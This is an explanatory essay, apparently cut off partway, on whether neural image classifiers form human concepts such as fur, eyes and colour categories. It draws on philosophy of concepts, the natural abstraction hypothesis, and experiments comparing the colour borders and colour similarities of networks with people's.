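# Whether AI systems form the concept of fur or eyes from correlations people do not track

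## What it means for a network to have the concept of fur

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label such as "cat", "owl" or "trout". Most classifiers today are artificial neural networks. Engineers train such a network by adjusting millions of numbers inside it until its output matches the labels people have given a large set of pictures. They do not write rules for sorting the pictures or define fur or eyes for the network. Researchers who examine trained networks nevertheless report parts that respond to furry surfaces or to eyes, and some methods for explaining AI systems to users assume that these parts represent what people mean by "fur" and "eye".

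A classifier that correctly labels furry animals in ordinary photographs may have the same concept of fur that people have. It may instead have a different concept that covers nearly the same animals, or only a stand-in that works on ordinary photographs and fails elsewhere. A good score on ordinary photographs is compatible with all three, so deciding whether the classifier has the concept of fur requires both an account of concepts and evidence beyond the score.

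### How a classifier comes to sort pictures

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel. The network consists of many small calculators, called units, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The output is the unit's activation for that picture. Each layer takes the activations of the layer before it as input, and the last layer produces one score for each label.

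The weights start out random. During training, the program computes its scores for a labelled picture, a loss function measures the error, and gradient descent shifts every weight slightly to reduce that error. After very many repetitions, errors become rare. No step in this procedure refers to fur, but if some weights happen to respond to furry surfaces, and this helps to separate cats from trout, training strengthens them.

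Here, a feature is any quantity the network computes from its input, whether or not people have a name for it. It can be the activation of one unit, or a direction, which is a weighted sum of the activations of several units in a layer. If three units have the activations 2, 0 and 5, a direction with the weights 0.5, −1 and 1 has the value 6. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, repeats the usual account of how features build on one another, in which the first layers represent colours and simple textures, and later layers represent fur, eyes and ears, and then whole animals.

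Which features a network learns depends on the list of labels. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a language model will never learn a distinction that never improves its output, and the same applies to classifiers. The presence of fur helps separate cats from trout but not from dogs, although the kind of coat may help with dogs. Räz similarly observes that horns are useful for recognising cows but contribute nothing positive to recognising cats or dogs.

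The goal of training can also be described mathematically. Let X be the picture and Y the label. If every mistake counts the same, the best possible classifier gives each picture x the label y that is most probable given that picture, meaning the one with the highest P(Y = y | X = x). *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) finds strong empirical evidence that networks come close to this ideal in many settings, though theory does not yet explain why. But the ideal concerns only the link between pixels and labels, so a classifier can meet it using patterns that cause the label, result from it or merely accompany it. The ideal also places no constraint on pictures that never occur. No camera has recorded a trout with fur, for example, so a network could give any answer for that picture and still reach the best possible score.

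### Extension and meaning

Philosophers disagree about what a concept is, and a demanding enough definition would settle the question in advance. If concepts require consciousness, for example, few people would say that a classifier has any. It is more interesting to ask whether a network meets a modest standard. Räz treats concepts as abilities that don't require mental states, and this section does the same. In this sense, a network has the concept of fur if it can sort things into fur and not fur, and use that sorting in further inference or action.

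A distinction that goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege separates a concept's meaning from its extension, the collection of things it applies to. On a farm, "animal with fur" and "animal that suckles its young" have the same extension. They differ in meaning because they support different inferences. A person who knows that an animal has fur can expect it to shed hair, and a person who knows that it suckles its young can expect it to produce milk. The extensions also differ once sea animals are included, since dolphins suckle their calves but have no fur.

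People who label photographs use their knowledge of what the labels mean, but the network receives only the labelled instances, which Räz calls a partial extension. He argues that a network can still grasp some of the meaning if its features stand in the right inferential relations, such as that a cat is an animal and has a head, four legs and usually fur. He finds evidence that networks learn relations of this kind among things nobody labelled. He is less sure that researchers can tell what a feature means, because they identify it by looking at instances that activate it, and those instances can fit more than one meaning. For example, where people see an aeroplane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

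For Freiesleben, a concept both sorts objects and enables whoever has it to do certain things. A child, for example, has the concept of addition if she can solve moderately hard sums she has never seen. If she can do this for positive numbers but not for negative ones, she has learned the concept to some degree. Freiesleben defines a human concept as one that at least one person uses and can communicate about effectively.

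### When part of a network represents a concept

From these two roles Freiesleben derives two conditions. A part of a network, be it a unit, a direction or a whole layer, represents a concept if it satisfies both:

- Co-activation: the part becomes active when the input contains an instance of the concept.
- Functional role: removing or altering the part removes or alters what the concept does in the network's predictions.

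He compares this to physics, where the variable m in Newton's law of gravitation represents mass because increasing m leads to the prediction of a stronger pull. By the same reasoning, a direction represents fur if its activation rises when furry animals appear and if silencing it makes the classifier worse at judgments that should depend on fur. Both conditions are needed. A direction might track fur reliably even though no later layer uses it, and damaging a unit that contributes to every label would make the classifier worse at recognizing cats even if the unit had nothing particular to do with fur.

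Co-activation is too loose a criterion on its own. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish sensitivity from specificity. A feature is specific to something if it reaches its highest values only when that thing is present. A direction that rises for all fur, and equally for shag carpets and dry grass, is sensitive to fur but not specific to it, so "shaggy surface" would be a better name. Researchers who test it only on pictures of animals will not notice that it responds to other things.

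The philosopher Florian Boge doubts that even a well-behaved feature amounts to a concept. His standard is modest and comes partly from work on animals. The psychologist Irene Pepperberg asked a parrot named Alex whether objects, including ones new to him, were the same or different in colour, shape or number. Philosophers who discuss such cases infer that nobody has a concept in isolation. To have the concept of one colour, an animal also needs concepts of a contrasting colour and of at least two contrasting properties of another sort, such as two shapes, which it can combine with the colours. By this standard, a network with the concept of fur would also need a contrasting concept, such as feathers, and would have to be able to combine both with wet and dry. Concepts in this sense are also fairly stable but can be revised by experience. For example, someone who learns that fur traps warm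 air can work out that a shaved dog will feel the cold.

According to Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, networks develop functional concept proxies, which stand in for concepts. A proxy is defined relative to a set of tasks T. It plays the same causal roles as the concept in every task in T, but fails to do so in at least one task outside T. For example, a feature may work perfectly for labelling pet photographs but fail in a new task that depends on the connection between being a dog and having legs, ears and fur. Researchers can expose a proxy by altering the task slightly and examining the network's mistakes.

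The definition is permissive enough that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a stand-in for "person". Boge accepts this, but replies that engineers put that stand-in there, whereas networks develop theirs in training. A harder problem is that people also fail at some tasks. A child who cannot add negative numbers has an incomplete concept of addition, but few would call it a mere stand-in, so a single failure by a network is weak evidence that it has only a stand-in. Boge answers that the kind of failure matters, because a stand-in lacks links to related concepts or has links to things that have no meaning. He adds that a stand-in need not be inferior, since it may let a network succeed at tasks that no person can do with the concepts now available.

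Boge withholds the word "concept" mainly because training minimises one fixed loss, which seems to him too narrow a goal to produce something that can keep taking up new connections. This objection applies more strongly to a classifier, which has no way to incorporate the fact about warm air, than to systems that handle text and images together. Boge himself expected that it would be more defensible to attribute concepts to such systems.

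### Four kinds of cue

Fur is a property of the animal, but the network receives only cues, which are patterns in the picture that are correlated with that property. Freiesleben distinguishes four kinds of cue, using the example of a network that tells sweaters from shoes. The first is the shape of a sweater, which defines it. The second includes pleats and shoelaces, which make one answer more likely and which people also use. The third is a texture typical of sweaters, which makes "sweater" more likely but which people do not use. The fourth is spurious, such as a background or colour that happens to go with sweaters in one collection of pictures. Cues for fur and eyes can be divided in the same way.

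| Kind of cue | Fur | Eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Defining | Many separate hairs growing densely from an animal's skin | An eyeball with iris and pupil, set in a head |
| Likely, and used by people | A soft outline, whiskers, tufted ears | Two dark round spots above a nose or beak |
| Likely, but not used by people | Minute regularities in brightness from pixel to pixel along the hairs | Minute regularities in brightness around the rim of the pupil |
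| Spurious | A sofa or a lawn behind the animal | Sharp focus, if the photographers always focused on the eye |

Some entries in the table are less certain than they look. Texture is an incidental sign of a sweater, but being furry means having a certain kind of surface, so a network that relies on visible texture may be closer to the human concept of fur than it would be to the human concept of a sweater. An eye, by contrast, is an organ for seeing, which a photograph cannot show. A teddy bear's glass eyes have every cue the table lists as defining, but they cannot see.

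Whether a cue is likely or spurious also depends on the setting. Freiesleben cites a network that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Snow was an excellent predictor in those photographs, and it would be in any set where snow and species were correlated in the same way. Training selects cues only by how well they predict, and Freiesleben concludes that networks may use all four kinds. He speculates that people probably ignore many more useful cues than they use.

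### The case for shared concepts

Many machine-learning researchers expect networks to develop the same concepts that people have. In Freiesleben's reconstruction, they reason that networks now perform tasks that only people could perform before, and that people perform these tasks using concepts. For example, people take a picture to be composed of objects and a text to follow rules of grammar. The researchers conclude that networks must have developed the same concepts to do the same tasks. The argument depends on this last step, which assumes that there is only one good way to do them.

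Freiesleben takes transfer learning as evidence that networks learn reliable and general features, and it does lend that view some support. Engineers routinely take a network trained on one set of labels, keep most of its weights and adapt it to another task with little new data. This would not work if the network's features tracked only quirks of the original dataset. But it does not show whether people use the same features, because a pixel-level regularity of fur that nobody can see would transfer just as well.

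*Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Chris Olah and colleagues, proposes a stronger claim, which it calls universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a group of features together with the weights that connect them. The article presents universality as speculation. If it is true, features depend more on the pictures and the tasks than on the random starting weights. Even so, different networks could share features that differ from the ones people use.

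The natural abstraction hypothesis fills that gap because it covers people as well as machines. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, defines abstracting as summarising the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away from it. He proposes that most human concepts are such summaries, and that a wide range of minds and machines will arrive at approximately the same ones. For example, knowing that a cat has long grey fur helps predict what one will see from its other side, feel when stroking it and find on the sofa, whereas the position of each hair is relevant to almost nothing else.

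Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of this idea into a theorem. Two agents, Alice and Bob, observe the same things and make the same predictions about them, but each explains the observations by hidden variables of their own. Let the observations be two patches of an animal's coat, X₁ and X₂, and let Λ be Alice's hidden variable, for instance the type of coat. Λ is a "natural latent" if it meets two requirements:

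- Mediation: given Λ, the patches are independent, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Whatever one patch reveals about the other, it reveals by way of the type of coat.
- Redundancy: either patch alone is enough to determine Λ. In terms of entropy, which measures remaining uncertainty, H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

Suppose that Bob's variable also satisfies mediation. Then Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he has chosen, if and only if hers is a natural latent. If hers is a natural latent, each patch alone determines it. All information that the patches share runs through Bob's variable, so his variable must contain hers. Conversely, Bob is free to choose the patch X₁ itself as his variable, or X₂. Alice's variable is sure to be a function of whichever he chooses only if each patch determines it, which is the redundancy requirement.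 If the requirements hold up to a small error, Alice's variable is still a function of Bob's up to a small error.

This is the most exact argument available for shared concepts, but it has limits. Wentworth and Lorell assume agreement on predictions, and they note that natural latents do not always exist. Even the coat is an imperfect example, because the same light falls on both patches and connects them in a way unrelated to fur. An image classifier predicts labels from pictures, not patches of pictures from one another, so the assumption of agreement does not apply to it directly.

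Requiring Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's is also a weak condition. Bob meets it even if he only stores the raw pixels of one patch, because the type of coat can be worked out from them. He might have no part that becomes active for fur and no part whose removal would matter, so he need not meet either of Freiesleben's conditions. The conclusion is much stronger when both variables are natural latents, because each then determines the other, and Alice and Bob differ only in notation.

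### The case against, and the replies

The opposing argument is that labels cover only some of the things a concept applies to, so many concepts fit them. If whiskers, coat texture and a domestic background all accompany the label "cat" throughout the training pictures, a network has the same training loss whether it relies on one of them or a mixture. This resembles Nelson Goodman's riddle of induction, about predicates that fit every past case but diverge in future ones. Such divergence is observable, and Freiesleben and König (2023) note in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* that models fitted to exactly the same data, with similarly high scores, disagree on inputs unlike their training data.

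Defenders of shared concepts can reply that more varied data rule out the rival cues. If the training set includes cats in the snow, for example, a sofa no longer reliably predicts the label. Freiesleben agrees that better data often prevent such mistakes. But this works for spurious cues because they sometimes fail, and new pictures can include those cases. A pattern in real fur that people never notice will still predict fur in every new photograph, so adding photographs will not train the network to ignore it.

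Freiesleben and König also argue from the purpose of concepts. People share concepts partly because they have to communicate with one another about the world, and training does not require a classifier to do this. People also face a great variety of tasks, whereas a single simple task does not require abstract concepts if a shortcut will do. If this is right, the argument from shared tasks has a faulty premise, because people use the concept of fur to judge warmth, diagnose mange and buy a coat, and they did not form it by labelling photographs.

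Wentworth and Lorell in effect reply that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, too few to single out one meaning among all conceivable ones. Babies must therefore do nearly all the work of identifying candidate meanings before they hear the word, and so before communication could enforce agreement. This is a good argument that conversation is not the main source of shared concepts among people. It shows less about networks, because babies have human brains, eyes and hands, and any of these could be why they arrive at the same candidates. For networks, Wentworth and Lorell rely on other evidence, chiefly that researchers can merge or graft separately trained networks and that many of the structures inside them look familiar to people.

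The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* uses an example to show how a system's senses affect the concepts it forms. Two systems have identical goals and equal freedom to explore, but one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. Only the first develops an abstraction for "blue". Few defenders of the hypothesis would count this as evidence against it, since the second system never had the information. But the same reasoning would also excuse differences between a classifier's concept of fur and a person's, because a classifier has never touched anything, and softness and warmth are a large part of what fur is to people.

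Critics commenting on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the post in which Wentworth set out the project, also point out that people with much the same brains divide the world differently across languages, cultures and academic fields. One critic proposes separating the claim that useful abstractions exist from the stronger claim that there is only one natural set. Another expects much more convergence on concepts that depend mostly on the thing itself, such as "tree", than on those that depend on human history and instinct, such as "justice". Fur and eyes are like trees in this respect, so they are a favourable case for the hypothesis, and a clear failure on them would damage it more than a failure on justice.

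One reply in that discussion is that natural abstractions are approximately discrete. People on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but two minds that both have an intuitive notion of snow will not have notions that differ only slightly. If this also holds for networks, then one possible answer to the opening question, that the network has a different concept that covers nearly the same things, should rarely be correct. A network would either share the concept of fur or be doing something recognisably different.

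No argument on either side settles the question for an actual network. Even Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), who are committed to finding intelligible mechanisms in networks, leave it open. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they observe that networks often rely on concepts that are not obvious to people, and they only conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise.

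### Four tests

**Agreement on ordinary inputs.** Researchers show the network new photographs of a familiar kind and compare its judgments, or the values of one feature, with people's judgments. A feature that disagrees with people here cannot stand in for the concept even in ordinary use. Agreement rules out very little, because the cues a feature might be tracking occur together in such photographs.

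One test of whether a network has the concept of fur is whether it agrees with people when cues conflict. A picture of a shaved cat on its usual sofa shows the whiskers, ears and background but no fur, and people judge by the fur. If a feature in the network still signals fur, it has been tracking something else, and researchers can find out what by changing one cue at a time. Artificial pictures are useful for this. But if a picture could not occur in the world the training data came from, an odd answer shows which cue the network follows and is not evidence that the network learned its task badly.

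One test of whether a network has the concept of fur is whether it agrees with people about borderline cases. Hedgehog spines, a bumblebee's bristles and the pile of a plush toy are doubtful cases of fur. Similarly, some people consider the round spots on a butterfly's wing doubtful cases of eyes, while others say they are plainly not eyes. Because people disagree about such cases, just as languages differ on where one colour ends and the next begins, the network should be judged by whether it differs from people more than they differ from one another. A network that handles conflicting cues as people do but consistently draws the border elsewhere would have a different concept that applies to nearly all the same things.

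**Causal role.** Researchers test whether a network uses a feature by silencing it (ablation) or amplifying it and observing which outputs change. If a direction represents fur, silencing it should impair judgments that depend on fur, but not the ability to tell an owl from a trout. Freiesleben considers much of the evidence about single units weak on this point. A positive result is informative, but if nothing changes, the network may not use the feature, or a second feature may carry the same information and have taken over. Distinguishing these possibilities requires silencing both features.

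## Colour categories in people and in trained networks

To judge a network on borderline cases, researchers need a property with many such cases and a way to find out where people draw the line. Colour is easier to use than fur, because bristles, down and plush do not lie on a single scale. The hues of the spectrum shade into one another, yet people sort them into a handful of categories such as green and blue. A researcher can go from green to blue in small steps, note where a person's answer changes, and present the same steps to a network.

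Languages also divide the colours differently, so comparing them is one way to measure how much people disagree with one another. In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed that eleven basic categories are enough to describe the colour words of a wide range of languages, and that one universal process guides how they develop. The World Color Survey, which grew out of their work, recorded the names that speakers of many languages give to 330 standard colour chips. Later researchers found statistical regularities across cultures in such data, while others stressed the differences.

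Researchers still dispute why colour categories fall where they do. De Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, review evidence on both sides. Infants who cannot yet speak pay more attention when a colour changes from one category to another than when it changes within a category. A patient known as RDS has trouble naming colours but can still sort them. Both findings suggest that the categories do not depend on words. But children find colour names hard to learn, and researchers who looked for colour categories in baboons found none. A network can provide evidence that children and baboons cannot, because researchers choose everything it learns from and can train it to recognise objects without giving it any colour words.

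### Colour words as a compromise

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, explain the differences between languages by a single trade-off. A language with many colour words lets a speaker be precise, but each extra word is one more distinction to keep up. Their account uses the information bottleneck, a framework that Naftali Tishby and his collaborators developed for deciding which details of a signal are worth keeping. On this account, the naming systems of actual languages come close to minimising the quantity

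I(M;W) − β · I(W;U)

U is the colour. M is the speaker's meaning, a slightly blurred impression of the colour that leaves open several colours, some more probable than others. W is the word. I(A;B) is mutual information, the number of bits by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The first term measures how much of the speaker's exact meaning the word has to preserve. The second measures how much a listener learns about the colour from the word. β sets how large an increase in the first is worth accepting for one more bit of the second.

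Suppose, for example, that a world has only four colour chips, all equally likely, and that perception blurs chip 1 with chip 2 and chip 3 with chip 4. Given an impression from chip 1 or chip 2, the colour is equally likely to be either. The four impressions are still four meanings in the model, so a language could in principle give each its own name.

| Naming system | Cost, I(M;W) | Information, I(W;U) | Total when β = 2 |
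|---|---|---|---|
| One name for all four chips | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| One name for {1,2}, another for {3,4} | 1 bit | 1 bit | −1 |
| One name for {1,3}, another for {2,4} | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 |
| Four names | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 |

A listener who hears the name for {1,2} can rule out half the colours and so gains one bit. The name for {1,3} uses just as many bits, but it goes with an impression that means "1 or 2" or one that means "3 or 4", so all four colours remain equally likely and the listener learns nothing. With four names, the speaker uses a second bit, but the word for chip 1 still leaves the listener undecided between colours 1 and 2 because that distinction was already lost in perception.

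The system with names for {1,2} and {3,4} has the lowest total of any possible system when β is greater than 1, because a word cannot convey more information about the colour than it preserves about the meaning, and the meaning contains only one bit about the colour. If β is less than 1, conveying information adds more to the total than it subtracts, so a single word for everything has the lowest total.

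Using more names can lower the total if the blur is only partial. Suppose an impression from chip 1 is right nine times out of ten, and the colour is 2 the rest of the time, and likewise for the other chips. Four names then convey about 1.53 bits, while the names for {1,2} and {3,4} still convey 1. The four-name system has the lower total once β exceeds about 1.9. Languages can thus differ in how many colour words they have while all of them put their borders where perception keeps the total low.

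According to Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, the colour divisions that Zaslavsky and colleagues derived closely match those of real languages, which differ mainly in how many colour words they have. Their predictions depend on an assumption about how often speakers need to talk about each colour. De Vries and colleagues see this as a weakness, since the colours people most need to talk about are largely those of useful objects. A theory of communication may therefore succeed because it incorporates facts about objects.

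### From colour words to hidden layers

Räz uses colour naming as an analogy for what might happen in a network's hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output. Tishby and his collaborators had argued that these layers reflect the same kind of compromise. For a picture X, a layer's activations T and a label Y, the layer would minimise I(X;T) − β · I(T;Y). A layer that did this well would discard every detail of the picture that doesn't help predict the label.

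In the analogy, a colour-naming system corresponds to the way a layer divides up its activation patterns, and a single colour corresponds to a cluster of patterns with a meaning. The number of colour words in a language depends on what its society needs to communicate, and the number of concepts in a network would depend on the list of labels and the layer's capacity.

Concepts would therefore form as a set. When a language gains colour words, the borders of the existing ones shift, and Räz expects something similar in networks. If so, adding a hundred dog breeds to the list of labels might change what a network's feature for fur covers. A layer with too little capacity might also merge two concepts, much as some languages use a single word for two colours.

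Räz acknowledges limits to the comparison. Most colour words exclude one another, whereas an animal can have fur and eyes and be a cat. Colour words also form a single level, while a network builds its later features out of earlier ones. It is also unclear what would force a network to compress anything, since many successful networks have far more weights than their task seems to need. The randomness of gradient descent may cause the compression instead. Other researchers dispute whether the information bottleneck describes training, and when Räz wrote, hardly any work connected the theory to concepts in actual networks. His analogy is best taken as a prediction that a network's categories depend on its task, and colour is one of the few domains in which researchers have tested a similar idea.

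### Seven borders in a network trained on objects

De Vries and colleagues took their method from a 1971 experiment on pigeons. The birds first learned to match colours to one of three samples. The experimenters then showed them new colours and noted the hues at which the birds switched from one sample to another. When they repeated the procedure with different training colours, pigeons switched at similar hues, which suggested that the pigeons had colour categories of their own.

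In place of the pigeon, de Vries and colleagues used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with eighteen layers, trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They replaced its output layer with a new one that had four to nine outputs and kept all the other weights fixed. A simple classifier like this, trained to predict a labelled property from the activations of a finished network, is called a probe.

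The pictures for the new task showed the word "color" in a single hue on a grey background. The researchers trained the probe on hues from a few narrow bands that together covered a fifth of the hue circle, then tested it on hues from the whole circle. They did this 150 times for each number of outputs, shifting the bands slightly each time, for a total of 900 training sessions.

Suppose one band is green and the next is blue. The training does not specify the hue at which the network should switch from one answer to the other. If the network's activations represent hue as a smooth quantity, the switch should occur about halfway between the bands and move when they do. If the activations represent categories, the switch should stay at the same hue when the bands move.

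The borders mostly stayed in place when the bands moved, though they were not perfectly fixed. The changeovers clustered at seven or eight places on the hue circle, and a peak-detection program found seven. De Vries and colleagues measured how far they had to shift the results of one session to match those of another. These distances overlapped by 74 per cent with those from a network trained directly on the seven categories, and by 48 per cent with those from a simulation in which the borders moved with the bands. They differed significantly from both, so the network's representation of colour is closer to a set of categories than to a smooth scale, but is not purely either.

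A second method searched for borders without starting from these. People see two colours on the same side of a border as more alike than two equally distant colours on opposite sides. A network with categories should therefore learn a class quickly if its colours all lie between two neighbouring borders, and slowly if they straddle a border. The researchers began with 100 random sets of seven borders and briefly trained the probe on each. They recombined the sets it learned best and repeated the process for 40 generations. In twelve repetitions, the search settled close to the borders from the first experiment, except between green and turquoise, where people also vary most.

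To find where people put the borders, the researchers gave ten observers, two of whom were also authors, a version of the same task on a tablet. Observers saw a coloured ring in the centre and tapped whichever of seven coloured disks looked most similar. Each observer did this 1,225 times, with 35 ring colours and 35 sets of disks. As in the network, the borders stayed in the same place when the disks changed, the categories were narrow between red and yellow, and green was the broadest.

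The evidence that the observers' colour categories match the network's is weaker than the rest, because it rests on a comparison of two sets of plots. The statistical test showed that the ten observers agreed with one another far more than expected by chance, but it did not measure how closely they agreed with the network. The plots support a match in the broad layout of the categories. They are weaker evidence for a match in exact positions, which is where a different concept covering nearly the same colours would show up.

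The researchers then trained the same architecture on the same ImageNet pictures to tell natural scenes from man-made ones. This network also had some stable borders, but they did not divide the hue circle the way people do. Since both networks learned from the same pictures, the colours in the photographs cannot be the whole explanation. The result fits Räz's expectation that the task shapes the set of concepts. But the tasks also differed in their number of possible answers, since one had 1,000 and the other only two. Colour distinctions are more useful to a network that has to separate lemons from limes, whether or not object recognition itself is special.

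### What the borders reveal about cues

A network's colour borders can match people's for different reasons, and de Vries and colleagues looked into several. The most obvious was brightness. On the hue circle they used, yellow is much lighter than blue, so the probe could have told them apart by lightness alone. The first experiment could not rule this out, however well its borders agreed with people's, so they repeated it with backgrounds of random brightness and grey words scattered behind the coloured one. Some borders moved a little, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

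The photographs explain part of the layout. When the researchers grouped the vivid hues in about 535,000 ImageNet pictures into seven clusters, many but not all of the edges between clusters fell near the network's borders. The categories were also present at the network's first stage, well before any stage that could represent an object. Later stages mainly sharpened them, above all between cyan and blue. Even an untrained network with random weights showed a weak and very noisy tendency towards fixed borders. A network trained on photographs whose hues the researchers had shifted at random did not keep the hues in order.

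The most likely explanation is that the borders between colour categories come largely from the colours in photographs, and that learning to recognise objects preserves them through the network's later layers. Human categories may have a similar origin, since people live among the objects in the photographs. But cameras record three colour channels because human eyes have three types of colour receptor (many birds have four), so a network trained on photographs learns from data already tailored to human vision. This may explain some of the agreement between the network's colour categories and people's.

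For saturated hues, the network's colour categories cover similar ranges to people's, even though it was not taught any colour words. This supports the view that a shared world can produce shared categories. A concept also includes the inferences people draw from it, and the result is weaker evidence about those. People use "red" to judge whether a tomato is ripe or a wound is fresh, but a network could divide the hue circle exactly as people do without linking red to ripeness or fresh wounds.

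The experiments also did not establish that the original output layer used the colour categories to recognise objects, although the probe learned to use them. De Vries and colleagues infer that it did, because the categories persist as far as the last layer. In one experiment, they trained a new output layer on 14 kinds of line drawing, each filled with colours from its own narrow band. The new layer then recognised the drawings well in other colours from the same category and, in most cases, much worse in colours from across a category border. So an output layer can combine these colour categories with shape. Silencing the colour information would test whether the original output layer does.

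Fur is a harder case than these coloured words. On a flat patch of colour, the pixel values are nearly the property itself, and when brightness varies at random, a network has little else to use. In photographs of animals, the cues for fur occur together, so the position of a category border would not show which of them a network uses.

Other work tests whether communication alone produces human-like borders between colours. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, trained pairs of networks to play a game in which a speaker names one of three colours and a listener picks it out. The networks first learned English colour words from people who had played the same game, then played with each other and were rewarded for success. They became better at the game, but their categories became less human. Human colour categories tend to be convex,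 meaning that any colour between two greens is also green, whereas the networks' categories had dents and gaps.

The researchers measured this for each word by drawing the smallest convex region around all the colours it covered and computing the share of that region the word filled. If the region around "green" contains 200 colours and the network uses "green" for 150 of them, the score is 0.75. Scores rose when a speaker had to communicate with 5 or 30 listeners in turn, probably because it could no longer develop private conventions with one partner. The most human-like vocabularies came from combining many listeners with moderate extra practice on rare words. These results give some support to Freiesleben and König's argument that people share concepts partly because they have to communicate, but they also qualify it, since a speaker could succeed with a single partner while using very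 odd categories.

### Similar colours and similar activations

A year after de Vries and colleagues published their study, Nadler, Darragh-Ford and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*. They tested how well three networks predict which colours people find similar. One was a ResNet trained on ImageNet. Another was a vision transformer, a more recent design that relates patches of a picture to one another. The third had learned to copy the style of one picture onto another. For comparison, they built a much simpler program from wavelets, which are filters that respond to patterns of a given size and orientation. Neuroscientists have long used wavelets to model early vision.

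The researchers ran each picture through a network and used the list of activations in a late layer, called the embedding, as the network's description of the picture. The network in effect treats pictures with close embeddings as similar. For plain coloured squares, the researchers compared this closeness with distance in a colour space designed to match human perception. The rank correlation was 0.95 for the wavelet program, 0.75 for the style network, 0.50 for the ResNet and 0.42 for the transformer.

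Next they showed 100 people two pairs of colours at a time and asked which pair's colours were more alike. About twelve people judged each of the 200 comparisons. The ResNet matched the majority in 56.5 per cent of them, where guessing would give 50. In one case it treated light brown and purple as more alike than light green and light yellow, while people consistently chose the green and yellow.

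These percentages need care because the researchers chose 140 of the 200 colour pairs on the basis that the wavelet program and the ResNet disagreed strongly about them. The other 60 were benchmark pairs on which the two programs roughly agreed. Where they disagree, if one program succeeds on a pair, the other is likely to fail.

| Share of comparisons matching the human majority | All 200 | The 96 without a benchmark pair | The 104 with a benchmark pair |
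|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelet program | 71.0% | 66.6% | 76.9% |
| Style network | 66.0% | 54.1% | 75.0% |
| ResNet trained on objects | 56.5% | 40.6% | 71.1% |
| Vision transformer | 46.5% | 38.5% | 53.8% |

On the comparisons that included a benchmark pair, the ResNet did nearly as well as the wavelet program. The low overall figure therefore overstates how often the ResNet would disagree with people about colours in general. But it did disagree with them on some comparisons, and the wavelet program was right about most of those. The transformer did badly throughout. The selection did not involve the transformer, so it explains less of that result.

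The two studies look contradictory because both examined the last layer before the output in a ResNet trained on ImageNet, but they analysed it differently. De Vries and colleagues trained a probe, which can find the few directions that carry colour and ignore the rest. Nadler and colleagues compared whole embeddings, in which every direction counts, including the many that respond to edges and textures. Two green squares can therefore have quite different embeddings even if the layer contains a good feature for "green". The studies also measured different things, and a network could place the boundary of green where people do but still differ from them on which of two greens is closer to a given yellow.

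The claim that "the network has human colour categories" is therefore too coarse. A system trained to read the network's last layer can recover colour categories much like people's, but these categories do not organise the layer as a whole. To explain a network's decision, it is enough to find a colour category that the output depends on. For the network to serve as a model of human vision, its colour similarities must also match people's, and on this evidence they do not match well.

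De Vries and colleagues found similar borders in deeper versions of ResNet and in most of the other designs they tried, but not in VGG-19. Nadler and colleagues' style network, which came closest to people among the three, was also a VGG-19. The two VGG-19 results may differ because of what the networks had learned or what the experiments measured, but nobody has varied these separately.

### Later tests, with names and partial membership

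More recent models can take a picture and a question and reply in text, so researchers can ask them to name colours. Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) repeated Berlin and Kay's experiment on such models in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*. The results cover six models, although the abstract gives the number as five, all with between seven and nine billion parameters. Each model had to name each of the 330 chips with a single word.

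On 111 chips that are clear examples of their colour, the models matched people's colour names 83 to 100 per cent of the time. On all 330 chips, they scored 64 to 83 per cent. The second comparison used two computer models of human colour naming as its standard, so some of the mismatch may come from errors in those two models. The drop is still what one would expect if the tested models agree with people on central cases and differ near the borders between colours. Testing only central cases can therefore overstate the agreement.

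The researchers then asked each model for an everyday name for each of 957 colours, 100 times per colour. The models shared 21 terms, which made up about two-thirds of the answers. Two models, GLM4.1V and MiniCPM, rarely used any others. Others, such as Qwen2.5, often added words like "light" or "dark", but were less consistent. Only two of Qwen2.5's names appeared in all 100 answers for at least one colour, compared with 24 of GLM4.1V's. These differences between models are at least as striking as those between the models and people.

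The colour names a model uses do not depend on vision alone. Gomez-Villa and colleagues compared four sizes of one model family with the same vision component but different language models, and found that the colour vocabulary changed noticeably. The models also shared 22 colour terms in Chinese but only six or seven in French, Italian and Portuguese, which the researchers attributed to uneven training data. A wrong colour name may therefore come from a poor link between a good visual category and a word, and even a correct name is weak evidence of how the vision component alone divides the colours. In another experiment, with rendered objects, models named the same colour differently depending on the object, so results from plain colour patches may not apply to photographs.

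People often feel that a colour is partly red and partly brown, but to name it they have to choose one. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, tested whether networks represent such partial membership. They compared the networks with a model of human colour naming built from a survey of 2,496 people. The model gives every colour a degree of membership in each of 86 overlapping categories. The researchers showed eleven image encoders (networks that turn a picture into an embedding) the 330 World Color Survey chips, as flat patches and as shaded spheres.

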